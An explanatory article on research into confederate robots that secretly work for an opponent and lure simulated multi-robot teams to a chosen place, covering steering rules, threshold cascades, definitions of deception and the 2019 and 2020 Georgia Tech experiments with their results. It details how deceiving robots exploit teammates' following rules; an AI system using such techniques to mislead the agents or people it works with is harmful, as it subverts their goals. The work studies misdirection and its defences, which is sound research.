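# Deception by Confederate Agents in Simulated Multi-Robot Teams

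## What a confederate robot is, and why robot groups follow one another

A confederate robot works for an opponent while passing as an ordinary member of a team. Robots that work in groups often decide where to go by watching the robots around them, and a confederate exploits this. For example, a dozen identical robots might be wandering about a yard, two of them confederates for an opponent who wants the team at the far fence. One confederate sets off quickly towards the fence, and the other hurries after it. The robots nearest to them have instructions to join in once they see two others moving fast, so they follow. The robots further back see a larger group moving and follow as well.

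The *deceiver* is the person, organisation or opposing group of robots that sets out to mislead the team. A *mark* is a robot the deceiver wants to mislead. The *leader*, the robot that set off in the yard, knows the place the deceiver has chosen and heads for it. The *confederate*, the robot that hurried after it, mills about with the marks, looks like them and moves much as they do. Its job is to help the leader draw them along. Pettinati, Arkin and Krishnan call this robot a "shill", a word from confidence games, in *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, a simulation study from the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Misdirection in Robot Teams*, a set of slides from the same project, takes the three-shell game as a model. In that game, shills play and win while no marks are at the table, which makes the game look worth joining.

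Engineers build robots that follow their neighbours because such robots need no central controller to direct them to the work. Arkin's laboratory had earlier borrowed a rule called lek behaviour from birds that gather to display. It draws a robot towards others that are "moving with intent", meaning faster than a set speed, and it helped robots form groups around tasks. Pettinati and his co-authors acknowledge that the rule also leaves a team open to misdirection. *Exploiting Robotic Swarm Characteristics for Adversarial Subversion in Coverage Tasks* (Sanghvi, Nagavalli and Sycara, 2017) similarly argues that swarms whose members are alike and anonymous cope well with losing and gaining members, but that the same traits let an adversary slip in members of its own.

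### Steering by adding arrows

How a fast-moving, unfamiliar robot can influence another robot's steering depends on how that robot steers. The misdirection experiments use behaviour-based control, which Arkin (1989) developed in *Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation* for a single robot navigating among obstacles. He split navigation into small behaviours such as "stay on the path" and "avoid that obstacle". Each behaviour uses only the sensor data it needs and outputs a vector, which has a direction and a length. The robot adds the vectors and drives along the sum. Each behaviour computes its vector only for the robot's current position and doesn't plan a whole route, so the method is fast enough to run while the robot moves.

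In the Georgia Tech simulations, each arrow also has a weight, and the program adds the weighted arrows and multiplies the sum by the robot's baseline speed. Suppose a robot is heading for a goal due east, and its goal-seeking behaviour outputs (1, 0), one unit east and none north, with a weight of 2. Another robot is 1 metre to the south. The collision-avoidance behaviour outputs an arrow pointing away from the neighbour with length (R − d)/R, where d is the distance to the neighbour and R is the radius within which neighbours count. If R is 2 metres, the arrow is (0, 0.5), and we can give it a weight of 2 as well. The weighted sum is (2, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1). At a baseline speed of half a metre per second, the robot travels 1 metre east and half a metre north in the next second.

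Arrows can also cancel. Arkin gives the example of a robot told to move ahead, keep to the sidewalk and avoid obstacles when an obstacle blocks the whole sidewalk. The sum of the arrows shrinks to zero and the robot stops. His remedy was to let the behaviours communicate. The stay-on-path behaviour detects that the robot has stalled and weakens its own arrow, so the robot wanders off the sidewalk and round the obstacle. The arrow then returns to full strength. In a hallway, where leaving the path would mean hitting the wall, the behaviour does not weaken its arrow, and the robot stops and requests a new plan.

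The sum of the arrows doesn't show why each arrow is there, so a deceiver can exploit it. If a mark has an arrow pointing towards fast-moving robots, anyone who can put a fast-moving robot in its view can influence its steering.

### Copying headings and counting heads

The experiments use two rules for following. One is to copy the neighbours' direction. This rule comes from Boids, Craig Reynolds's 1987 model of a bird flock, in which each simulated bird keeps clear of its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and stays near the middle of them. Chen and Arkin, in *Counter-Misdirection in Behavior-based Multi-robot Teams*, list Boids among the standard models of group movement. In the alignment model, which keeps only the matching, each agent turns to the average heading of its neighbours. If four neighbours point north and a planted fifth points east, the agent turns to about 14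 degrees east of north, and the robots that copy it next are copying a heading that is already slightly off.

The other rule is to count how many others are moving before following them. Pettinati and colleagues introduce it with a man milling around a stadium car park before an event. A woman strides past him, away from the stadium, and he thinks little of it. When a second man nearby hurries after her, the first man follows, as do several people behind him. He moved only after seeing two people go. The second man may have been curious or working with the woman, and the first man can't tell which.

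This is the threshold rule, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter developed to explain crowds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do a thing before that person does it. Granovetter assumed that people weigh the benefits of joining against the risks. Joining a riot gets safer as the riot grows, since the police are less likely to catch any one rioter, and people differ in how much safety they need. In his example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

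If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody joins and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are the same by any ordinary description. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer people's dispositions from what the crowd did.

In his notation, r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower. The share rioting at the next step is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], so the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. In the original crowd, F(0) is 1 per cent, F(1 per cent) is 2 per cent, and the share climbs one point at a time to 100 per cent. In the altered crowd, F(1 per cent) is still 1 per cent, so the riot stops growing at 1 per cent.

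The same arithmetic shows how much one confederate can change. If a planted rioter joins the altered crowd and starts at once, two people are rioting, which is enough for both people with threshold 2 to join. That makes four, which is enough for the people with thresholds 3 and 4, and the riot spreads to everyone. The plant has set off 99 people without having to persuade any of them directly, because he took the place of the missing person with threshold 1. A deceiver who knows a group's thresholds can therefore work out how many confederates to bring.

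The riot example may overstate how fragile real cascades are. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added noise to Granovetter's model by replacing his fixed trigger with a probability that rises smoothly as turnout approaches a person's threshold. They also let people drop out again. At their milder noise setting, someone whose threshold is one percentage point above the current turnout joins with a probability of about 0.45, and someone twenty points short with a probability of about 0.02. Small gaps in the thresholds then mattered much less, because somebody usually joined by chance before their threshold was reached. They also describe a crowd in which everyone has a threshold of 1, so all are keen to join but nobody goes first. A little noise can set such a crowd going, and one planted member clearly could too.

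Robot marks resemble the noisy crowd more than the tidy one. A mark counts only the robots it can see within a certain distance, so two marks a few metres apart may get different counts. It keeps counting, and when fast-moving robots pass out of sight, its count drops below its threshold and it goes back to milling about. In Granovetter's basic model, people cannot leave the riot once they join. Marks can stop following, so a deceiver has to keep their counts above their thresholds for the whole journey.

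### Deceiving something that has no beliefs

Whether a machine that counts fast-moving objects can be deceived depends on the definition of deception. On the traditional analysis, a deceiver intentionally causes the victim to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that this excludes much animal deception. For example, females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception without assuming that either insect has beliefs about the other.

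Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, took their definition from biology for this reason. They define deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", intended or not, and break it into steps that apply easily to the yard. The deceiver selects a false communication (a fast run towards the fence) and transmits it. The mark receives it (a change of position on its sensors) and interprets it (one more robot moving with intent), and the interpretation changes what the mark does.

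In their running example, a robot hides from a searcher in one of three corridors. The searcher gets +10 for finding the robot and −10 for missing it, and the robot has gone left. False tracks make a wrong corridor look like the one worth +10, so the searcher, choosing sensibly from the payoffs it perceives, goes the wrong way. The deceiver therefore has to know how the mark perceives and chooses. Colour camouflage does nothing against a robot that senses infrared, and a confederate that copied the marks' paintwork but not their speed would gain little if the marks also take speed into account.

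In *Deception*, the philosophers Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte (2017) offer a more careful version, in which a state is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it does misinform. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts make a thumping noise, for example, but they exist because they pump blood. A function can come from natural selection or from a designer's intention. Wagner and Arkin describe a robot example of the first, from experiments by Floreano and colleagues in which robots from genetically dissimilar colonies, selected individually, evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not. The confederate is an example of the second, because somebody wrote its behaviour.

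One objection is that the confederate manipulates the mark but doesn't deceive it. The mark follows a rule and the confederate triggers it, and nothing in that process counts as being misinformed. Artiga and Paternotte themselves describe a case that supports this objection. Some parasites alter the nervous system of a small crustacean so that it swims near the surface, where a predator will eat it and carry the parasite to its next host. The parasite gains and the crustacean acts against its own interests, but it would be odd to say that the parasite had deceived it.

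The best reply looks at how the mark goes wrong. The parasite tampers with the machinery, as an attacker would by breaking into a mark's software and changing its threshold from 5 to 1. A confederate leaves the machinery alone and, like the firefly, gives it the kind of input it exists to read, in this case a fast robot driving past the mark's sensors. A later paper, Artiga and Paternotte's *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), builds this into the definition of a deceptive trait. Such a trait partly copies some model, and its function is to put the receiver into the same state that the model would, except that the state is now false. The receiver needs only a state that can be accurate or inaccurate, not concepts or anything as rich as human belief. Krstić, in *We Should Move on from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception* (2023), adds that manipulation still has no satisfactory definition,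 and he counts the functional account as the best theory available. If he is right, calling the confederate's work "manipulation" does not settle much.

It is harder to say exactly what is false, because the confederate really is moving fast and the mark's count is correct. The falsehood has to lie in what the count is meant to indicate. A threshold makes sense because several members heading the same way suggests that each had some reason to go. The confederate had no such reason; it moved because the leader signalled. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) draws on a definition by Ward and colleagues in which a target "accepts" a proposition when it acts as though the proposition were true, whether or not it has a mental belief. In this sense, the marks falsely accept that ordinary teammates have found somewhere worth going. This interpretation reads a purpose into a few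 lines of code, and anyone who rejects it can still call the behaviour "manipulation".

Researchers also disagree about whether to define deception by who benefits. Artiga and Paternotte leave benefit out of their definition because people tell white lies that help the listener and sometimes harm the teller. In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez objects that functional theories fail for signalling between parties whose interests fully agree. Neither problem arises in robot misdirection, where the deceiver chooses the destination for its own advantage. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that definitions based on behaviour are too coarse to explain why a language model acted as it did. This objection does not apply to these robots either, because a published list of behaviours and weights explains their actions.

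### Sheepdogs, broken robots and false names

Before anyone tried confederates, robots had herded ducks into pens and flocks of birds away from airports, mostly by acting like predators. Pettinati and Arkin's *Push and Pull* describes that work as using fear "as opposed to deception". Yet Arkin's *Misdirection in Robot Teams*, an abstract on the ethics of the subject, lists a robot sheepdog as an example of robot deception because it aims to deceive the sheep. The difference in method matters more than the label. Sheep can tell the dog from the flock and move away from it, while a confederate works only as long as the marks take it for one of themselves and move towards it.

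A broken robot can do the same damage as a confederate without anyone deceiving the team. If a fault sends one robot racing across the yard, its teammates will count it as moving with intent. The functional definition separates faults from deception by their origin. Artiga and Paternotte give the parallel case of a capuchin monkey that makes an alarm call because it wrongly thinks a predator is near. The call misinforms the troop, but that is not its function. A robot that sees only the movement can make little use of this distinction. *An Investigation of the Vulnerabilities of Scale Invariant Dynamics in Large Teams* treats hardware failure and a malicious adversary together, as two ways in which a team's sensors can become permanently corrupted. But faulty robots have no destination, so several of them would agree on a direction only by accident, whereas a leader and its confederates agree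 on one by design.

A confederate is a single real robot, and the robots it deceives are right to count it once. This differs from forging identities, where one machine poses as many robots on the team's network.

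## Driving and luring a robot team: the 2019 push-and-pull experiment

In Pettinati and Arkin's *Push and Pull* (2019), one robot drove the marks from behind while others called them forward. This was the first attempt at team deception by Arkin's laboratory, which had previously studied robots that deceive alone. The United States National Science Foundation funded the work through an exploratory grant from October 2018 to March 2021. The project aimed to misdirect robot teams and to counter misdirection because, according to Arkin's project poster, deception among groups of machines will become more common. Pettinati and Arkin had in mind robot football and military operations, where an opponent gains by controlling where a team goes.

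### Sheepdogs, decoys and false alarms

The idea of pushing comes from robots that herd animals. In *Experiments in automatic flock control*, Vaughan, Sumpter and colleagues (1999) built a robot that moved twelve ducks around a circular arena 7 metres across. An overhead camera tracked the flock as a single blob, and the robot steered by two arrows. One pointed at the flock and grew longer the further the flock was from the goal. The other had a fixed length and pointed away from the goal. While the ducks were far from the goal, the robot closed in and moved round to their far side, so they fled towards the goal. As they neared it, the first arrow shrank and the robot backed off. Over seven three-minute trials, the flock's average distance from the goal was 1.67 metres, which includes the time the ducks took to get there.

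A sheepdog also has to deal with strays. Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014), in *Solving the shepherding problem*, simulated a dog that switches between two jobs. While all the sheep are within a set distance of the flock's centre, the dog goes behind the flock and drives it. If any sheep drifts further out, the dog goes behind the furthest one and pushes it back towards the centre. The simulated dog divided its time between the two jobs much as a real dog did with 46 sheep wearing GPS trackers.

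Both methods rely on animals bunching together when a predator approaches. Biologists call this the selfish herd, because an animal in the middle is less likely to be caught. Pettinati and Arkin point out that robots don't necessarily behave this way, so they also looked at how animals and people use deception to move others.

Capuchin monkeys drive each other away from food with false alarms. Wheeler (2009), in *Monkeys crying wolf?*, hung platforms of banana pieces in an Argentine forest and recorded which monkeys gave the call for a snake or wild cat when there was nothing to set it off. He heard such calls in 25 of 499 observation periods, and 24 of them came from low-ranking monkeys, which cannot win food in a contest. Some listeners ran higher into the trees, which gave the caller a chance at the food. A robot could clear an area similarly, but the robots it deceived would scatter.

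To bring the robots to one place, the deceiver also needs something that attracts them. Some slaughterhouses have kept a "Judas" sheep to lead new arrivals inside, because sheep follow other sheep.

The three-shell game uses both methods on the same victim. Gristly History's *Thimblerigging* describes the game using David Maurer's fieldwork on the slang of American swindlers in the 1930s. An inside man runs the shells and keeps up the patter. An outside man stands beside the mark, pretends to be another customer and remarks how easy the game looks. Near the end, he lifts a shell to show the mark where the pea is and palms it at the same time. The mark then bets everything he has. In Pettinati and Arkin's reading, the outside man pushes the mark towards the bet while the inside man pulls him in.

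### The field and the robots

The simulated field measured 60 by 240 metres. Either 4 or 12 marks began in a circle with a 10-metre radius, and the goal was a circle of the same size 200 metres away. In some trials, a round obstacle with a radius of 3 or 10 metres stood directly between the two circles. Robots could not see each other through it.

The deceiving team had a *pusher*, one or more *lures*, or both. Like a sheepdog, the pusher found the centre of the marks it could see and headed for a point 6 metres from it, on the side away from the goal. The lures, which Pettinati and Arkin call shills, began by milling about among the marks under the same movement rules. When the pusher set off, they headed for the goal with some random wobble, emitting a "follow me" call. A lure knew where the goal was, so it acted as both a leader and a confederate. Arkin calls it "a leader proxy" in his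 project slides.

Each mark ignored the deceivers, except to avoid collisions, until it reached its threshold. It then moved away from the pusher and towards the nearest lure. The pusher, the lures and any marks already responding to them all counted towards the threshold, which was 1 for half the marks and 2 for the other half. Seeing one pusher and one lure was enough to set off any mark. The experiment therefore tested whether the deceivers could keep a group of easily persuaded robots together over 200 metres, and it provides little evidence about robots that are hard to persuade.

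Pettinati and Arkin tried six deceiving teams: the pusher alone; one, two or three lures alone; and the pusher with one or two lures. They tested each team with two group sizes and three obstacle settings, for a total of 36 conditions, and ran 20 trials of each. A trial ended when all the marks had reached the goal or after 2,000 steps.

### Why pushing alone failed

The pusher alone brought no marks to the goal in its 120 trials. A mark's avoidance arrow points away from the pusher, regardless of where the goal is. Marks directly ahead of the pusher ran towards the goal, but those on either side ran outwards, so the group split as the pusher arrived. The pusher steered by the centre of the marks, which was now an empty patch of ground between the two halves, and it stayed there. Roboticists call such a trap a local minimum, because any small movement away from the spot gets undone. When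 the simulation ran past 2,000 steps, random movement eventually freed the pusher, and it drove one mark to the goal.

Ducks tend to regroup after their flock splits. Vaughan and colleagues suggest that a robot could back away when it sees the flock spreading out, and wait for the birds to regroup. Backing away would not have helped here, because nothing drew the marks towards each other.

For later work, Pettinati and Arkin propose a more sophisticated pusher and marks that are attracted to one another. The sheepdog simulations by Strömbom and colleagues suggest that a better pusher would not be enough without that attraction. The simulated dog always succeeded when each sheep moved towards the centre of its nearest neighbours and those neighbours made up at least 53 per cent of the flock. It rarely succeeded when the sheep responded to only a few neighbours. A dog that responded only to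 the 20 sheep nearest to it could also get stuck between clusters, much as the pusher did. The 120 failures are therefore evidence about pushing marks that do not flock, and a pusher alone might do much better against a team with a flocking rule.

### What the lures added

Adding a single lure to the pusher changed the result completely. The table gives the average percentage of marks that reached the goal.

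| Deceiving team | 4 marks, no obstacle | 4 marks, small obstacle | 4 marks, large obstacle | 12 marks, no obstacle | 12 marks, small obstacle | 12 marks, large obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 lure | 21 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 lures | 18 | 14 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 lures | 25 | 21 | 10 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Pusher and 1 lure | 100 | 90 | 79 | 46 | 38 | 42 |
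| Pusher and 2 lures | 93 | 83 | 58 | 58 | 40 | 44 |

With four marks and no obstacle, the pusher and one lure brought in all four marks in all 20 trials, while one lure alone brought in about a fifth of the marks. Two lures without a pusher moved only 18 per cent, so the number of deceivers alone does not explain the difference. Pushing and pulling together did significantly better than pulling alone, and the number of lures had no significant effect on the share of marks moved.

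These percentages mean that a lone lure on open ground brought in slightly less than one mark per trial on average, whether it started with four marks around it or twelve.

The paper's formulas suggest why. A lure's pull on a mark has strength d/10, where d is the distance between them in metres, and drops to zero beyond 10 metres. The lure's arrow towards the goal has length 1. If all the robots have the same baseline speed, a mark keeps pace with the lure only when its arrow also has length 1, which happens at d = 10. The mark therefore falls back to the edge of the lure's range, where a random wobble can take it out of range for good.

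A pusher behind the mark reduces the pull that the mark needs to keep up with the lure. The push has strength (10 − p)/10, where p is the mark's distance from the pusher. The pusher tries to stay 6 metres from the centre of the group, and at that distance the push is 0.4. The mark then needs a pull of only 0.6, so it settles about 6 metres behind the lure, with 4 metres to spare. This calculation is only a rough guide because it ignores random movement and the marks' avoidance of each other, but it fits the large gap in the table.

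### Larger groups and extra lures

With twelve marks, the pusher and lures moved between 38 and 58 per cent of them. The group kept splitting, and they never brought in all twelve. On open ground, the pusher and one lure still brought in between five and six marks on average, more than they could have taken from a group of four. A deceiver meant to thin out a team would therefore do better against a large one, but it would fail if it had to bring the whole team to one place.

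Real sheep seem to follow the opposite pattern. According to the news report *Sheepdog Trials Provide Inspiration for a New Autonomous Robotic Swarm Algorithm*, Saad Bhamla and his colleagues studied footage of sheepdog trials and found larger groups easier to control, because more of the animals feel protected in the middle. Pettinati and Arkin's marks had no such reason to stay together. But the comparison may not hold for groups this small. In the simulations by Strömbom and colleagues, the share of time the dog spent collecting strays rose with flock size up to about 40 animals, then began to fall.

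A second lure made a small group slower. In trials where all four marks arrived, Pettinati and Arkin found that one lure with a pusher took significantly fewer steps than two lures with a pusher, both on open ground and with the small obstacle. They attributed this to a loss of cohesion. Each mark follows the nearest lure, and the two lures wobble towards the goal on separate paths without adjusting to each other or waiting for the marks. Four marks that would have followed one lure in a bunch can therefore split into two pairs. The pusher still steers by the centre of all the marks it can see, which now lies between the pairs, so it is not properly behind either of them. The trial continues until the last mark arrives, so its length depends on the slower pair.

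The difference disappeared with the large obstacle. All the robots tended to catch on it, and the time they lost there mattered more than how closely they kept together. Their arrows probably came close to cancelling out, as on Arkin's blocked sidewalk. Pettinati and Arkin suggest that more random movement might have got the robots around the obstacle sooner.

### Three runs on real robots

Akshay Krishnan then programmed the behaviours into the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech that researchers can operate remotely. The three runs used zero, one and two lures, each with three marks, one pusher and no obstacle. Without a lure, the group split, and the pusher got stuck for a while before it drove a single mark to the goal. With one or two lures, the marks travelled smoothly to the goal.

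These demonstrations show that the rules work on physical robots and that the pusher's trap also occurs outside the simulator. The researchers ran each set-up only once, so the results can't establish how often the method would work on hardware. They had also adjusted the settings to fit a much smaller space.

### A call that gives the lures away

The lures blended in with the marks only until they set off. From then on, each lure gave off its call, and the marks were programmed to follow the nearest robot giving it. The marks could therefore tell lures from ordinary teammates. In their next study, Pettinati and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the 2019 pushers and lures as "identifiable as different from the marks themselves".

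The marks in the 2019 experiment could have picked out a lure by its call alone, and a team that discovered the trick could defend itself by deleting the rule for following that call. The shell game's shills are harder to spot because the swindlers hire them from the local crowd and they behave like any other customer. Capuchins can also resist deception, but with more difficulty than the robots. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, found hardly any acoustic difference between false alarms and real ones, and when they played both kinds away from contested food, the monkeys reacted to them equally often. During competition over food, listeners often ignore the alarm, but they have to judge from the situation rather than the sound of the call.

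## Confederates that look like everyone else: the 2020 simulations

In their next study, Pettinati and colleagues removed the call that had set the lures apart. They presented the work, *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in August 2020. The marks in this version follow any robot that moves fast enough, so a confederate can attract them by driving off. The deceiving team has one leader, up to two confederates, and no pusher.

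### What each robot does

The leader waits until all the other robots are wandering inside the starting circle. It then drives up to them, signals the confederates and sets off for the goal, 200 metres away. Only the leader has the goal's location. It steers by adding together a vector towards the goal, a vector away from any obstacle and some random variation to make its path look natural.

Until the signal, a confederate runs the same program as a mark. It wanders, stays near the start and keeps clear of obstacles and other robots. At the signal, it switches, without counting anything first, to the program of a mark that has reached its flocking threshold. It also adds an arrow towards the leader whenever the leader is in view.

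Once a mark reaches its threshold, it drops the arrow that kept it near the start and adds an arrow towards each fast robot it can see. Its program doesn't send it back to the start if its count falls again, so even a failed misdirection could leave marks scattered along the field.

The field, the goal circle and the limit of 2,000 steps were the same as in the 2019 experiment, and each step stood for one second.

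### What a mark can see

A mark calculates a robot's speed from the straight-line distance between its current position and its position ten steps ago. If that distance is 8 metres, the speed is 0.8 metres per second. If the robot drove 8 metres in a loop and ended up 1 metre from where it began, its calculated speed would be only 0.1 metres per second. The rule therefore picks out robots that move away from their earlier positions and ignores those that wander around the same area.

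It also adds a delay. Suppose the cut-off for moving with intent is 0.5 metres per second and a robot sets off from rest at 1 metre per second. The robot needs five steps to get 5 metres from its old position, and no mark counts it as fast until then.

To make this comparison, a mark must know which robot is which from one step to the next, so Pettinati and colleagues gave every robot its own colour. When they call the confederates "indistinguishable" from the marks, they mean that a mark can't tell which side a robot is on, though it can tell individual robots apart. A mark's program doesn't check whether any other robot works for an opponent.

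The count doesn't depend on direction either. The man in the car park followed because two people hurried the same way, but a simulated mark with a threshold of 2 would respond just as readily to two robots speeding off in opposite directions.

### How hard the robots pull

Duncan, Ulam and Arkin (2009) developed the arrow towards fast robots in *Lek Behavior as a Model for Multi-Robot Systems*. They intended it for robots that parachute into an area and then have to find one another and form working groups. Each robot repels others that come very close and attracts those further off. It does neither in a buffer between the two zones, where its teammates settle. The attraction weakens as a robot nears the buffer, which keeps it from overshooting. In simulation, three robots formed a rough triangle, four a square and five a pentagon.

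Duncan and colleagues also let chosen robots, which they called "hotshots", attract the others more strongly, so a hotshot could steer the group without sending it messages. They noted that such a group is vulnerable if its leader fails or is destroyed. The marks in the 2020 simulations use a version of the rule in which only fast-moving robots attract others.

Call the distance to a fast robot d, the radius of the zone with no attraction D, and the furthest distance at which attraction works A. The pull is then

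lek pull = (d − D)/(A − D), for d between D and A, and zero otherwise.

If D is 5 metres and A is 25 metres, a fast robot pulls with a strength of 0.25 from 10 metres away and 0.75 from 20 metres away. The pull grows with distance until A, then drops to zero, so a robot 26 metres away has no pull.

A confederate's attraction to the leader works like a 2019 mark's attraction to a lure:

leader pull = d/R, for d up to R, and zero beyond it.

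Here R is the furthest distance at which the confederate responds to the leader. Each pull has its own weight. A robot has a separate lek arrow for every fast robot in range, and these add up, but a confederate has only one arrow towards its leader. Once the marks start following, a confederate near the front therefore has many arrows pointing back towards the marks and only one pointing forwards.

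### Why a confederate can stall

A made-up example shows how much the lek weight matters. D stays at 5 metres and A at 25, and R is 20. The leader has reached the centre of the goal circle and stopped, so it no longer counts as fast and exerts only the leader pull. Six marks are following in a bunch 7 metres behind the confederate. Each pulls the confederate back with a strength of (7 − 5)/20 = 0.1, for a total of 0.6.

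If both weights are 1, the confederate stops 12 metres from the leader, where the leader's pull equals the backward pull of 0.6. The marks are then 19 metres from the centre of the goal circle, which has a radius of 10 metres, so none counts as delivered. If the lek weight is 0.1, the backward pull falls to 0.06 and the confederate stops 1.2 metres from the leader. This puts the marks 8.2 metres from the centre, inside the circle.

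With the higher weight, recruiting more marks makes the problem worse. Twelve marks at the same distance would pull the confederate back with a strength of 1.2, more than the leader can exert at any distance, so the confederate would turn round. These calculations leave out collision avoidance and random movement, but they match the simulations with the high lek weight, in which Pettinati and colleagues saw the group often stop just short of the goal, apparently because the two pulls cancelled as it approached the leader.

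A stalled group would also tend to break up. As the robots slow down, their ten-step speeds drop below the cut-off, the marks' counts fall, and the marks go back to milling about.

### The thirty conditions

Pettinati and colleagues ran every set-up with zero, one and two confederates. There were ten set-ups, which makes 30 conditions:

| Marks | Flocking thresholds | Confederates' lek weight | Obstacle |
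|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | two marks at 1, two at 2 | high | none, small or large |
| 12 | six marks at 1, six at 2 | high | none, small or large |
| 12 | one mark at 1; two each at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6; one at 7 | high or low | none or large |

The obstacles were the same two discs as in 2019, centred 120 metres along the line from start to goal.

In many trials, nearly all the marks reached the goal or nearly none did, so the researchers compared medians using the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks the results and doesn't require them to follow a bell curve. Medians can mislead with results like these. If a method delivers everyone in 40 per cent of trials and no one in the rest, its median is 0, but if the success rate rises to 60 per cent, the median becomes 1.

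### Easily persuaded marks

The leader didn't need help with marks whose thresholds were only 1 or 2. The table gives the median share of twelve such marks that reached the goal over 20 trials per condition, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Obstacle | No confederates | 1 confederate | 2 confederates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 (0.283) | 1.0 (0.253) | 1.0 (0.293) |
| Small | 0.958 (0.390) | 0.958 (0.405) | 0.583 (0.384) |
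| Large | 1.0 (0.438) | 0.708 (0.374) | 0.667 (0.392) |

None of the differences between numbers of confederates were statistically significant. Pettinati and colleagues describe the medians for easily persuaded marks as all at or near one, but that is too favorable a description of the trials with obstacles and two confederates. In those trials the confederates seem, if anything, to have got in the way, as we might expect, because the marks behind them could hold them back.

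All the confederates in these trials had the high lek weight, so the results show that the leader could manage alone and that confederates of this type added nothing. Confederates with a low weight might have helped the leader get past the obstacles, but nobody tested them on easily persuaded marks.

The leader's success is surprising because in the 2019 experiment, a lone lure brought in an average of 8 per cent of twelve marks with the same thresholds over the same open ground. The most likely reason for the difference is that these marks also followed one another, while the 2019 marks followed only the nearest lure. A mark that lost track of the leader could still follow the marks ahead of it. The two studies may also have used different ranges and weights, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

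### A group that is harder to persuade

Confederates made a difference only when the marks' thresholds ran from 1 to 7 and the lek weight was low. With the high weight, the number of confederates again made no significant difference, and the median share of marks delivered was below a quarter in every condition. With the low weight, and ten trials per condition, the medians and standard deviations were:

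| Obstacle | No confederates | 1 confederate | 2 confederates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 (0.167) | 0.417 (0.423) | 1.0 (0.053) |
| Large | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.478) | 0.0 (0.478) |

On open ground, the differences were highly significant (p < 0.001). A leader with two confederates delivered all twelve marks in nine of the ten trials, and the small standard deviation implies that ten of the twelve arrived in the remaining trial. A leader alone delivered a median of zero marks, so it must have delivered none in at least six of the ten trials.

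The middle figure, a median of 0.417, is harder to interpret. It equals five marks out of twelve, but it is the average of the two middle results, and the results had a large standard deviation. One confederate may have succeeded in some trials and failed in others without often delivering five marks.

### Working the cascade by hand

Granovetter's arithmetic gives a different prediction for this group if every mark can see every other robot and a robot counts as fast as soon as it sets off. The twelve thresholds are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7.

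The leader sets off alone, so one robot is moving fast. The mark with threshold 1 joins it, which makes two. Both marks with threshold 2 then join, which makes four. The four marks with thresholds 3 and 4 join next, which makes eight. The remaining five marks have thresholds of 5, 6 or 7, so they all join in the fourth round, and the leader has recruited the whole group.

Confederates shorten the process:

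| Robots moving fast | Leader alone | With 1 confederate | With 2 confederates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After round 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| After round 2 | 4 | 11 | 15 (all) |
| After round 3 | 8 | 14 (all) | |
| After round 4 | 13 (all) | | |

In theory, then, the leader never needs a confederate, but in the simulation it delivered almost no marks without one. A weak pull can't fully explain this, because a lone leader on open ground usually brought in all twelve of the easily persuaded marks. Changing the thresholds changed the result, so the leader probably failed because too few marks counted enough fast robots at the same time. Limited sight and slow timing could both cause this. What follows is inferred from the rules, since the published results give only the share of marks that arrived.

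Sight matters first because only one mark has a threshold of 1, and if it doesn't see the lone leader leave, no other mark can follow. Suppose six of the twelve marks, picked at random, can see the leader. The chance that they include the one mark that can start the cascade is 50 per cent. If a confederate travels beside the leader, any of three marks can start the cascade, and the chance that at least one of them sees the pair is 91 per cent. With two confederates, any of five marks can start it, and the chance rises to 99 per cent.

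Granovetter acknowledged this weakness, warning that his simple model assumes "complete connectedness", where each person responds to everyone else in the crowd, and that this assumption is often inappropriate. He also ran simulations in which friends influenced each other more than strangers did. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, everybody riots if all influence is equal. When friends had more influence, the most common outcome under most of the settings he tried was a single rioter.

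Timing makes recruitment even harder. A recruit helps to recruit others only once it counts as fast, and the pull formula makes a lone follower slow. Using the earlier made-up ranges, with a weight of 1 and a baseline speed of 1 metre per second, a mark 10 metres behind the leader feels a pull of 0.25 and moves at 0.25 metres per second. If the cut-off is 0.5, the other marks don't count it as fast. It reaches the cut-off only when the leader is 15 metres ahead, and its ten-step speed takes more steps to catch up. By then, the marks with threshold 2 may no longer have both robots in view. Three deceivers at 10 metres would pull with a combined strength of 0.75, so the first recruits would get up to speed quickly, while the deceivers were still close.

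Research on animal groups offers some support. In *Escape cascades as a behavioral contagion process with adaptive network dynamics* (2024), Wu, Zheng and Romanczuk simulated 40 fish, one of which startles and darts away. Fish that see it may flee too, copying its direction, and the influence of one fish on another fades with distance. In most cases, faster escapes led to smaller cascades. Swimming towards the middle of the group strengthened the first fish's links with the others, while leaving the group, as the robot leader must to do its job, weakened them.

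A fish can add up signals from several brief glimpses, whereas a mark needs to see enough fast robots at once. Losing sight of a departing leader should therefore hurt a robot cascade at least as much as it hurts one among fish.

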